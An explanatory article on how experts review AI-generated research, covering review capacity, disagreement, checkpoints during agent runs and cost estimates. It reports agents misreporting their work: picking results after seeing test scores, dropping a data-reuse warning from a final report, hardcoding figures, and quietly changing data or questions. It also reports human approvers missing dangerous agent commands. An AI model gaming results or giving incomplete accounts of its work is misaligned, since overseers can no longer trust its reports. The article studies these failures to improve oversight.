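# Expert review of AI-generated research: limited capacity and conflicting judgements

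## What expert reviewers are asked to judge

In expert review of AI-generated research, people qualified in a field judge whether work that an AI system produced is correct, new and worth having. The practice grew out of peer review, in which journals and conferences ask a few researchers to assess a manuscript before publication, and it keeps most of peer review's forms. But AI systems can produce manuscripts and proofs around the clock, and the groups of agents in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) produced results faster than the people running them could assess them. The number of people able to judge such work grows slowly, and two experts who read the same piece often reach different verdicts.

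### What agents produce

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a search engine and a machine to run code on. It takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, so it can carry out a long task with little supervision. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts a system as a research agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research. A model does not qualify if a person prompts it and decides every step.

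Papers are the most familiar output. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 short machine-learning papers in 417 hours, at roughly $1,120 each. Other outputs are proofs, such as the AI solution in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and another AI system, Aristotle, wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Proposals describe research that nobody has done yet. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human and AI reviewers assessed 32 proposals, some written by people and some by AI models. Experimental results can also arrive without a paper. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), agents wrote, altered and ran training code across more than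 220 experiments, and a reviewer of that work would examine more scripts and measurements than prose.

### Four judgements in one verdict

A reviewer who recommends accepting any of these has made at least four judgements, often without separating them. The first is that the work is correct, which means the proof holds, the numbers are right, and the code does what the text describes. The second is that it is new and wasn't already published decades ago. The third is that it is significant, meaning that people in the field have a reason to want it. The fourth is that the conclusions follow from the evidence, since a paper can report true measurements and still draw much too broad a claim from them.

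Erdős problem 728 shows that a result's validity, novelty and significance can be separate questions. A computer check established that the proof was valid. But the first AI argument resolved only one version of the problem, and people on the Erdős problems website decided that a different version was the real one. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro extended its argument to cover that version. The evidence for novelty is a literature search that found no earlier solution, though one may exist, according to the write-up. On significance, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) places the problem among those that were "open but minor and yielded to known methods". The write-up values the result as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously. Both assessments can be right, because the theorem matters more to the history of AI than to mathematics. A problem's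 fame is also a poor guide to the significance of a result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions a result on a famous conjecture, but experts mostly care about the conjecture's two-dimensional case, which is still open.

Empirical papers show a similar split. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five agent-written papers and gave average marks out of 5 of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality, meaning how far the findings reach beyond the case studied. Human reviewers were less impressed by the correctness of the FARS papers. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave an average of 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution, which covers both novelty and significance. Presentation received the highest average, 2.46, but had the weakest link to a paper's overall rating, while contribution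 had the strongest.

The reviewers' most common complaint about FARS concerned the fourth judgement. Reviewers criticised the experiments in about 93% of the reviews, and in nearly half they objected that a paper's idea was tested on too few datasets or in too narrow a domain. Tang and colleagues had told reviewers not to mark a paper down for being short, so brevity explains only part of this criticism. Some papers did not support their central claim even by the standard of a short paper.

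### What a machine check can settle

Some of this work needs no expert. A machine check is a test that a computer can run without judgement, such as a proof checker, a rerun of code or a score on a fixed metric. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how hard each is to pass without being right. Proof checkers rank first, followed by executable tests and physical instruments. Human expert judgement ranks sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work ranks last. Experts rank below proof checkers because a fluent manuscript can mislead a specialist, while a proof checker's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the writing is.

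A proof is correct if its conclusion follows from its premises, and the proof assistant Lean can verify this. But it verifies only the statement that somebody encoded. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that acceptance by a proof assistant does not establish that the encoded statement is faithful to the informal one, or that the result is new. Ding and colleagues therefore grade each claim separately instead of giving a system a single grade. A theorem-proving system can earn the top grade for its proof and one of the lowest for its translation from English into Lean. They warn that readers tend to trust an unchecked claim more when it appears beside a well-checked one.

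Rerunning code is a limited check on AI-generated research. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, started with 188 agent-made repositories, each containing a report, code and results. They had to set 92 aside, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was missing. They warn that even when the code runs, it can reproduce the reported numbers without following the method that the report claims. A rerun alone would miss such a mismatch, for example when a script has the reported figure typed into it or the code defines a module but never calls it.

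A reviewer may also lack the information to interpret a rerun. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) observes that authors often know relevant details missing from their paper, and that the submitted code may contain a different version of a comparison method from the one in the paper. A reviewer can ask human authors about such gaps, but when an agent did the work, the answer may exist only in its logs, which may not have been kept.

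A literature search can prove that a result is old by finding it, but cannot prove that it is novel. *From Solvers to Research* reports on a project that classed 13 Erdős problems as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. Automated searches can also disagree. In *rTaste* (2026), two AI models looked for precedents to the same 415 proposed experiments. One classed 387 of them as distinct from existing work, and the other classed 298 that way.

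There is no machine check for significance or, outside mathematics, for the step from evidence to conclusion. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear criterion of success and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. One of their examples is working out what a research paper implies. Crisp tasks, by contrast, have a clear criterion, and experts reliably agree on the answer. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though hardly anyone could write down a rule for doing so. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think that many research tasks are of this kind.

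They also argue that agents make the problem worse. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, an agent might store a test for hidden scheming under a file name that reveals the test to the model taking it. This argument rests on how training works, not on a measurement of how much harder the errors are to find, but it is a reason not to assume that experts who are good at finding human errors will be as good at finding an agent's.

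In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of science, but he thinks the difficulty of a review depends heavily on the kind of research. He considers research easiest to evaluate when the goal is to increase a single number. In what he calls normal science, reviewers face vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was good and how to interpret its result, but experts keep correcting their answers against data and mathematics and have a fairly strong record of reaching consensus. Reviewers of conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the future, have little to rely on except thinking it over, and experts' record of reaching consensus is much weaker.

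### The output and the process behind it

A reviewer can evaluate a piece of work by examining the output or the process that produced it. For a string theory textbook, Carlsmith's example, an output-focused evaluation means reading the book and trying to understand its claims. A process-focused one considers the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Reviewers of human work rely on the process, perhaps more than they notice, because they usually have grounds to believe that a colleague was honestly trying to get things right. Carlsmith worries that such grounds are harder to find with an AI, so reviewers have to rely more on reading the output.

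Carlsmith defines process broadly, including how an AI behaves on other tasks, where people can check its answers. For a reviewer judging a single draft, process mainly means the code, the logs of each step and the attempts the agent abandoned.

Ding and colleagues argue for checking that record. An agent that ran fifty experiments and wrote up the best can produce the same manuscript as an agent that ran one, so their reviewer checklist includes the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. They also argue that human approval is only as reliable as what the human can see. In a study by Wang and Wang that they cite, people guided a coding agent by its visible output alone, and the agent never fully completed a task; giving access to the code put the work back on course. But the record is often missing. Of 24 research systems in the survey, 20 had released their code, but only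 nine had released execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that let someone repeat a run exactly). The sample is small, although a second coder who rechecked ten systems agreed with the first on released materials 90% of the time.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether logs and code help to detect faults in AI-generated research. They studied two automated research systems and found, among other faults, that both chose which experiments to report after seeing scores on the test data, which should stay hidden until the end. They then asked a language model to judge whether a piece of work contained such a fault. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Because the auditor was a model, these figures do not measure how much a human expert would gain, but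 a human reading only the paper would lack the same information.

Checking an AI system's working files can take a long time and still miss faults. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recounts how independent evaluators spent hours tracing one system's code and logs to find out what it had actually optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a case in which three AI auditors had access to an agent's working files. All three missed that the agent's final report had dropped a warning that it had used the same data both to choose a model and to score it.

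The FARS reviewers did examine the process. Tang and colleagues gave them each paper's code, logs and raw data and required them to check its claims against these. The reviewers described at least one integrity problem in 124 of the 282 reviews, such as numbers in the abstract that conflicted with the tables, or a method that was missing from the code.

### Two problems that draw on the same hours

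Anyone who organises such a review has to get through the work and be able to trust the verdicts. Review capacity is the number of reviews the available experts can complete in a given time. When agents produce more results than that, a backlog forms.

Trust in expert review depends on both reliability and validity. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different reviewers give the same item the same judgement. Validity is whether that judgement is right. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were when they widely agreed that light travelled through an aether. But poor reliability is itself a reason for concern. In one study, experts assessing AI safety proposals initially agreed at about the level of chance, so an author's result depended largely on who read the proposal.

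The usual way to check a reviewer's verdict is to get a second opinion. Another reviewer may catch what the first one missed, and a disagreement between them shows that the verdict was less certain than it looked. If both have the same blind spot, their agreement increases confidence in the verdict without making it more reliable. Expert time is also limited, so a second review of one result leaves less time to review others.

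A hypothetical research group runs agents that produce 40 paper-length drafts a month, each with its code and logs. Four experts each spend ten working days a month reviewing them, for a total of 40 expert-days. If one expert reviews each draft, every draft gets a full day, but every verdict rests on one person. If two experts each spend half a day on every draft, all 40 still get a verdict, but each expert has less time for the code and logs. If two experts each spend a full day on a draft, the group can review only 20 a month, and the other 20 are still waiting when the next 40 arrive.

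## Deciding when experts step in during an agent's work

The hypothetical group's experts read finished drafts, but they could also step in while an agent is working. An expert can approve every step before the agent takes it, approve the work at a few checkpoints, or review only the finished result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an agent's actions, reports that current agents typically run a task from start to finish and users inspect only the finished result.

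### What each arrangement costs

A single review at the end doesn't interrupt experts during the run or keep the agent waiting. It also lets the expert see the whole project, which can reveal faults that don't show in any single step, such as reporting only the best of fifty experiments. But an early mistake affects everything after it. An agent that picks an unsuitable dataset in the first hour of a 60-hour run can waste the other 59, and an expert may then spend a day reading a draft that was never going to work.

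Approval at every step could catch that choice within the hour, but it takes a lot of expert time. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a research project into 23 stages. If an expert took eight hours to get to each stage and 20 minutes to approve it, one project would use nearly eight hours of expert time and spend 184 hours, more than a week, waiting. The hypothetical group has one expert-day per draft, so its experts would have almost no time left to read the result. They would also have to interrupt other work 23 times and remember where the project stood.

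Checkpoints fall in between. With six approvals on the same terms, the expert spends 2 hours reviewing and the agent spends another 48 hours waiting for reviews to begin, so the run takes 50 hours longer. Over 40 drafts, reviewing takes 80 hours, or ten of the group's 40 expert-days. Checkpoints can catch a bad question or design before the agent builds on it, but a mistake made after the last checkpoint goes unnoticed until the final review.

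A system can also decide when to ask an expert. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes escalation triggers, which let an agent run until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. AutoResearchClaw has an option like this, which pauses when its estimated uncertainty is high and less often at stages where the researcher has nearly always approved. This saves time if the researcher was paying attention, but if they approved out of habit, the system will ask less often at stages that nobody was checking.

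### When a checkpoint pays for itself

A checkpoint is worth adding when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the work it would waste, exceeds the effort of the review plus the work lost to the delay.

To compare these, the group has to express them in one unit. Suppose it values an hour of expert time at $150, an hour of agent time at $20 and an hour of delay at $5. A 20-minute approval costs $50 and the delay of 8 hours and 20 minutes costs about $42, so the checkpoint costs about $92. A wrong turn that wastes 40 hours of agent time and two hours of expert time costs $1,100, so the checkpoint is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong turn is above about 8%. If the expert could respond within an hour, the threshold would drop to about 5%.

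This calculation assumes that experts notice every wrong turn. If they notice only half, the 8% threshold doubles to about 17%. The threshold applies to the chance of a wrong turn since the previous checkpoint, so two checkpoints close together are rarely both worthwhile.

How much work is wasted depends partly on what the system has saved. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026) gives the example of a workflow that prepares data, analyses it and makes a recommendation. If the analysis is wrong but the system kept a copy of the prepared data, only the last two stages need redoing. Saving copies takes no expert time, so it makes sense to start there before adding approvals.

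Besides wasting work, a mistake can survive the final review and mislead readers. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people reviewing AI drafts, compares the harm from an uncaught error with the harm from making other tasks wait for the same reviewer. In the model, review is worthwhile only if the risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises as reviewer time becomes scarcer.

### Where expert input helps most

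The rule favours checkpoints just before an agent commits a lot of work to a choice that depends on judgement. In *VALG* (2026), a system for machine-learning theory, human experts assess which gap in the literature to pursue and how to formulate the theorem. Once the theorem is fixed, AI reviewers check the proof against set criteria.

Agents sometimes go wrong at points that nobody can predict. *NORA* (2026), which describes an agent for spatial data science, warns that when code fails or a dataset is unavailable, the model may substitute other data, change the analysis or even reframe the question. A person then needs to decide whether the altered project is still valid. Agents can also scale back their goals without any such failure, and in one case they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

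Two case studies suggest that a long project may need few interventions. The materials-science project in *MatHarness* (2026) had nine human approvals at decision forks. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people stepped in only on strategy. For example, when progress stalled, they told the agent to prioritise structural changes over tuning. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. These cases show that such arrangements can work, but not that they work better than others.

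Liu and colleagues compared seven schedules for human input, from none to input at every stage, on ten machine-learning topics. They scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10 and counted a score of 5 or more as acceptance.

| Where the system received input | Stages | Valid papers (of 10 topics) | Accepted papers | Mean score of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Early stages only | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
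| Late stages only | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Literature, design and final quality | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Six selected stages, early and late | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

Early and late input fixed different errors. Early input made designs feasible, for instance by cutting an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late input kept the claims within what the agent had measured, but it couldn't supply evidence that the experiments had failed to produce. One project without human input compared eight ways of testing a model, and all eight gave results of zero. An automatic check flagged this, but the run continued. The paper then passed a check on its numbers because the zeros were real measurements. When the system received input at the six selected stages, the guidance included checking that the methods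 gave different results, and the final paper contained a usable comparison.

The evidence for expert input at six stages rather than 23 is weaker than it first appears. Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 87.5% for six stages and 50% for 23, but these exclude topics that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, seven papers were accepted with six stages and five with 23. The input also came from scripts rather than live experts, and for most of the 23 stages it was only an approval. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an expert thinks carefully at every stage. The amount of input is also unclear, since the paper gives both 6 and 19 as the number of interventions for the six-stage schedule.

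### The HLER study of human gates

A larger experiment used real human decisions in HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system of agents that produces empirical social science papers. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) introduced the system with two human gates, one for choosing the research question and one for deciding whether to publish. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) added a third between them, where a person reviews the identification strategy, the method by which a study tries to separate cause and effect from mere association.

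The main experiment had 200 runs, split evenly between two versions of the system and across four datasets. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same prompts for the reasoning tasks they shared. In the constrained version, fixed code prepared the data and computed the estimates, and a person made the decision at each gate. In the unconstrained version, the model wrote its own code for these tasks and moved from stage to stage without human approval.

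Three experts, all PhD-level economists or quantitative social scientists, graded every output without being told which version produced it. They passed or failed each one on three criteria, and the majority decided. Feasibility meant the available data could answer the question. Identification credibility meant the method could support a causal claim. Output consistency meant the text matched the estimates and the references were real.

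| Result | Constrained (100 runs) | Unconstrained (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on feasibility | 83% | 37% |
| Passed on identification credibility | 65% | 31% |
| Passed on output consistency | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failed run | 16% | 72% |

The graders' average Cohen's kappa was 0.67. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each uses each answer; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The outputs ranged from good to bad, which probably raised the kappa, because people agree more easily about such a mixture than about drafts of similar quality.

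The graders also named the main fault in each failed run. It was invented references or facts in 21 runs of the unconstrained version and 3 of the constrained version, an interpretation that didn't match the results in 18 and 3, an infeasible question in 17 and 4, weak identification in 15 and 5, and a data or code error in one run of each.

The fall in the failure rate from 72% to 16% overstates how much the papers improved. If a person refused to approve a flawed study for publication, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success, because the gate had stopped an unreliable claim. So 35 constrained runs could fail on identification while only 16 counted as failures. The unconstrained version had no gate, so its flawed studies could not count as successes in this way. For a group that wants usable papers, the better comparison is between the runs that passed all three criteria. The difference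 is still large, with at most 65 constrained runs passing against 28 unconstrained ones. This scoring also weakens the blinding, because a record that ends with a refusal at a gate can only have come from the constrained version.

The main experiment cannot separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code, so Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more runs, 20 for each combination of the two. Fewer runs failed when gates were added, both with the fixed code (four instead of seven) and without it (nine instead of 14), but with so few runs either difference could be chance.

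The constrained version helped most on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. This dataset rarely appears in the medical literature, so the result is consistent with the idea that oversight matters most on material unfamiliar to the model. Four datasets are too few to establish this, however.

The study did not measure how long people spent at the gates or whether different people would have made the same decisions. It also did not test other placements, so it cannot show that these three gates are the right ones. In one run, the system compared rural and urban residents to estimate how a health insurance scheme affected inflammation. A diagnostic showed that the groups were already on different trends before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. Early drafts understated this problem, and the person in charge stopped the run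 only at the publication gate.

In HLER, a run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about a dollar, so stopping it sooner would have saved little agent work. The gates' value has to come from keeping weak papers from readers and from making a person judge the method before seeing the final estimates. A reviewer who steps in only at the end already knows the results, and attractive results can make a weak method look better.

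### How developers ration their attention

Whether a checkpoint works depends on how closely people look. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. The developers put in most of their effort before and after a run. Beforehand, they agreed a plan with the agent, broke the task into small pieces and set limits, such as a list of files the agent must never delete.

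The developers rarely watched an agent work, and when they did, they mostly skimmed its logs or noticed that it was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway was also unreliable. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. If that is common, a checkpoint saves less work than the rule suggests, because the agent's earlier work is lost even when the mistake is caught.

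Reviewing the finished code took effort too, because each correction could change other parts of the code, so developers had to reread it. They paid closer attention when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. They also used four shortcuts: assuming the agent had followed its plan, treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming, and trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

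Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Some of the habits probably carry over to research, where agents also follow plans and write more code than people want to read. But these developers gave their agents small tasks, which made it fairly safe to ignore the middle of a run, while a research run can last for days. Watching a run that long continuously isn't realistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that real-time observation often demands more than users can keep up with. Relying on tests is also riskier in research, because no test of the code can show that an experiment supports the paper's conclusion.

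### Does constant approval train people to approve?

One objection to requiring approval at every step is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading, because most of the requests are probably safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

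In a more direct test, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one request during a coding session that researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But reports from real use also suggest that user review is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

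A few well-placed checkpoints are not enough on their own to prevent careless approval. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything by reflex. However, a plan gives people more to object to, and a high rejection rate doesn't mean that they find the serious errors. Fatigue is also only part of the explanation. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers missed the dangerous command, so asking less often would not have helped most of them. Experts at a checkpoint also need to see what the decision will change and have enough time to examine it, or they will sign off without properly checking.

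The plan is not always the best place for a checkpoint. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) cites a study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that human approval should come at the irreversible step. The developers who treated a plan as proof of what an agent had done took a similar risk. Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

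Some steps in research are irreversible, even when every file can be restored. Once an agent has seen its scores on the test data, later approval can't make that data a fair test again. A checkpoint just before that point would let an expert examine the design, the methods chosen for comparison and the rule for deciding which results to report while they can still be changed.

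## Estimating the expert hours a review will take

So far the hypothetical group has given each draft one expert-day, because it has 40 expert-days and 40 drafts, but a day may not be enough. The time a review takes depends on what the reviewer has to check. The group needs an estimate before its agents start, so that it knows how many experts to recruit or how many drafts to ask for.

### Building the estimate

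An organiser has to decide how many experts will review each item and how long each of them will spend on checking and on discussion. Someone also has to read the corrected version. Together these give:

total hours = items × (reviewers × (checking hours + discussion hours) + hours for corrections)

Suppose ten drafts each go to two experts, who each spend eight hours checking and one hour in discussion. One of them then spends three hours on the corrected version. Each draft takes 21 hours, and all ten take 210. An organiser who counted only the checking would have planned for 160 hours, almost a quarter too few.

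The hours needed for checking are the hardest number to choose. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* puts a careful peer review at several hours of an expert's time, with two or three reviewers for each submission. Rerunning the computations behind a result takes a person days or weeks, so hardly anyone does it. In an extreme case, referees worked for years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify the proof.

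Several hours is probably too little to review an agent's draft, even at the depth of ordinary peer review. Journals and conferences assume that an author has already checked the work. When agents produce more than the people running them can read, nobody has done that check, so the reviewer has to do it in addition to the usual review.

### Forty minutes for a short proposal

*TASTE*, a study by Baig, Joren and Benton, gives a timetable detailed enough to fill in most of the formula. AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals, each only 200 to 250 words long, written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Each of 45 prompts had three proposals, and four researchers judged the proposals for each prompt.

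The researchers worked through the prompts in groups of five. For each group, they had 90 minutes to score the proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss their disagreements in pairs. Four researchers spending 2.5 hours on each of nine groups comes to 90 hours, or 40 minutes of expert time per proposal.

Each researcher therefore had about ten minutes per proposal, six alone and four in discussion. One researcher working alone would have needed 13.5 hours for all 135 proposals. Having four readers raised this to 54 hours, and discussion added another 36. Combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%.

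At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for expert time, the 90 hours would cost $13,500, or $100 per proposal. Those hours are the scheduled time only, and exclude recruiting the researchers and teaching them the scoring rules. They also cover only a judgement of whether an idea is promising. A proposal has no results, code or logs to check, so 40 minutes each is a reasonable starting point for a batch of short ideas but not for papers.

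### The Purdue experiment

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* estimates the expert hours needed to review paper-length work, using a collection of unreviewed results. Two optimisation researchers at Purdue University ran agents for a few weeks and released everything the agents had produced by 25 September 2026. They gave the agents a scope, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. They did not contribute scientific ideas or correct the agents' science.

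The first prompt usually told the agents to build a collection of papers. The research prompts then let the agents choose the problem, asked for important and useful results rather than many, and required fresh agents to verify each one. They called a publishable result "a milestone, not a stopping point". Later prompts asked for papers on topics the agents had listed, with five agents reviewing each stage of the writing. They also asked for Lean proofs of results the agents recommended proving.

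Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran on one machine in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Based on session logs, thousands of agents appear to have taken part in total.

The researchers sorted the output into 45 potential papers and eight experimental programmes:

| Field | Items | Complete paper drafts | Pages written up |
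|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimisation with whole-number choices and nonlinear relationships) | 22 papers | 14 | 937 |
| Quantum interior-point methods (optimisation algorithms for quantum computers) | 15 papers | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 papers | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | 2 papers | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics (how clusters of particles grow and break up) | 2 papers | 1 | 59 |
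| Heterogeneous catalysis (reactions on solid surfaces) | 8 experimental programmes | 0 | 33 |

Of the 23 potential papers without a complete draft, nine share one long summary and 14 exist only as notes. The catalysis programmes are proposals, and nobody has run the experiments.

The researchers didn't know how long a proper review would take, so they assumed three working days per item to assess correctness, novelty and usefulness and make sure that someone fixes the mistakes. At that rate, 53 items would take one full-time reviewer roughly 160 working days, or over seven months.

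The researchers think three days is more likely too short than too long, and the page counts support this. The 14 drafts on mixed-integer nonlinear programming average 67 pages, so a reviewer would have to check about 22 pages of mathematics a day and also search for earlier versions of the results. Lean proofs could shorten some reviews. For example, one draft claims to disprove a published conjecture, and its main result has a Lean proof. A reviewer could skip that proof and check only that the formal statement matches the claim in the draft. The researchers had not yet done this for any of the Lean proofs.

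The 160 days also can't all come from the same person. The two researchers work on optimisation, but 16 of the 53 items are in areas of physical science that their colleagues study. At three days each, those items need 48 days from people with different expertise. A total of expert-days across all fields can look feasible even when one field has no expert available.

The researchers checked only part of the output and found no major scientific error in it. They expected the drafts to do about as well as a batch of human submissions. But they did not establish what fraction of the unchecked output was sound, and they were checking work from their own experiment. Agents had already found and corrected some errors, including major ones, before any person looked. No independent human reviewers checked the same material, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught those errors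 too, or how many remain.

One of the corrections shows why an estimate needs to include time for reviewing revised versions. The agents built a program to certify lower bounds (limits that no solution can go below) for optimisation problems. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent then found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the original bounds passed, and a new run certified 203. An expert who had spent three days on the first version would have had to recheck much of it.

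### What the review would cost

The agents ran on four subscriptions costing $800 a month in total. The researchers roughly estimated that the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices in the first four weeks. A review lasting 160 eight-hour days takes 1,280 hours. At $150 an hour, it costs $192,000, about 13 times the metered cost and 240 times the monthly cost of the subscriptions.

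| | Whole collection | Per item |
|---|---|---|
| Production, by subscription | $800 | $15 |
| Production, at metered prices | $15,000 | $283 |
| Review by one expert, three days per item | $192,000 | $3,600 |

Even at $75 an hour, the review would cost more than six times the metered price, and the two would be equal only if experts worked for less than $12 an hour. A second reviewer for each item would double the cost of review. However, the production figures leave out the researchers' own time and equipment, and subscription prices may not reflect what the computing costs the AI companies.

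The gap is smaller for systems that spend more on each paper. Each short machine-learning paper from the FARS system cost slightly less to produce than a day of expert time at $150 an hour. The gap may widen over time, because the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of about five to ten a year on the benchmarks researchers have tracked. But the most capable models have become more expensive.

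Review is expensive only in comparison with production by agents. The Purdue researchers note that a typical researcher in their fields publishes a few papers a year, mostly with coauthors, so three days is little time to spend on a sound new paper. The share of items worth having matters more. Each useful result costs about $7,800 in metered production and review if half the items survive, and about $39,000 if one in ten does. Experts could lower this cost by rejecting bad drafts quickly, but a bad draft can still take days to grade properly.

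### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished papers. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

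The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can control separately by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that can detect, without access to the correct answers, when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, money for computing and full web access. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a program for running agents on models from different companies.

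The team helped the agents by fixing a software bug, extending the five-day deadline by a day, and asking for a clearer rewrite because the first submissions were hard to read. Nobody told the agents which approach to take.

The paper on personality received 2 out of 6 overall, a reject, and the paper on the alarm received 1, a strong reject. Out of 4, they received 2 and 1 for quality, 1 and 2 for clarity, and 2 each for significance. Their marks were highest for originality, at 3 and 2. The graders were confident in their verdicts, at 4 and 5 out of 5.

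The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical problems on their own. Kirgis and colleagues blame five other weaknesses for the rejections:

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- They responded uncreatively to criticism. When AI reviewers objected to the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
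- They did not start again when an approach failed. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly, and both finished with over half of their model credit unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

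The team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw many of the same problems. This agent did find a real dataset whose data changed over time, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and left little of it for writing the paper.

The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and each had spent months on a different answer to the same question. One grader remarked, in an aside he would have left out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An independent reviewer might not have minded that. Both graders were also coauthors of the evaluation, and some of its core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the main objections don't depend on having a rival answer. One was that a few failed attempts to build an alarm don't show that nobody can build one. The team also released the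 reviews, so others can check the graders' reasoning.

These low scores are compatible with the more favourable impression from Purdue, because the agents there mostly did theoretical work, often with newer models, and the people running them had read only part of the output. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail. Before the runs, 12 collaborators guessed how likely an agent was to earn at least a weak accept, and their answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. An organiser would have similar trouble predicting how many drafts will need a second round of review.

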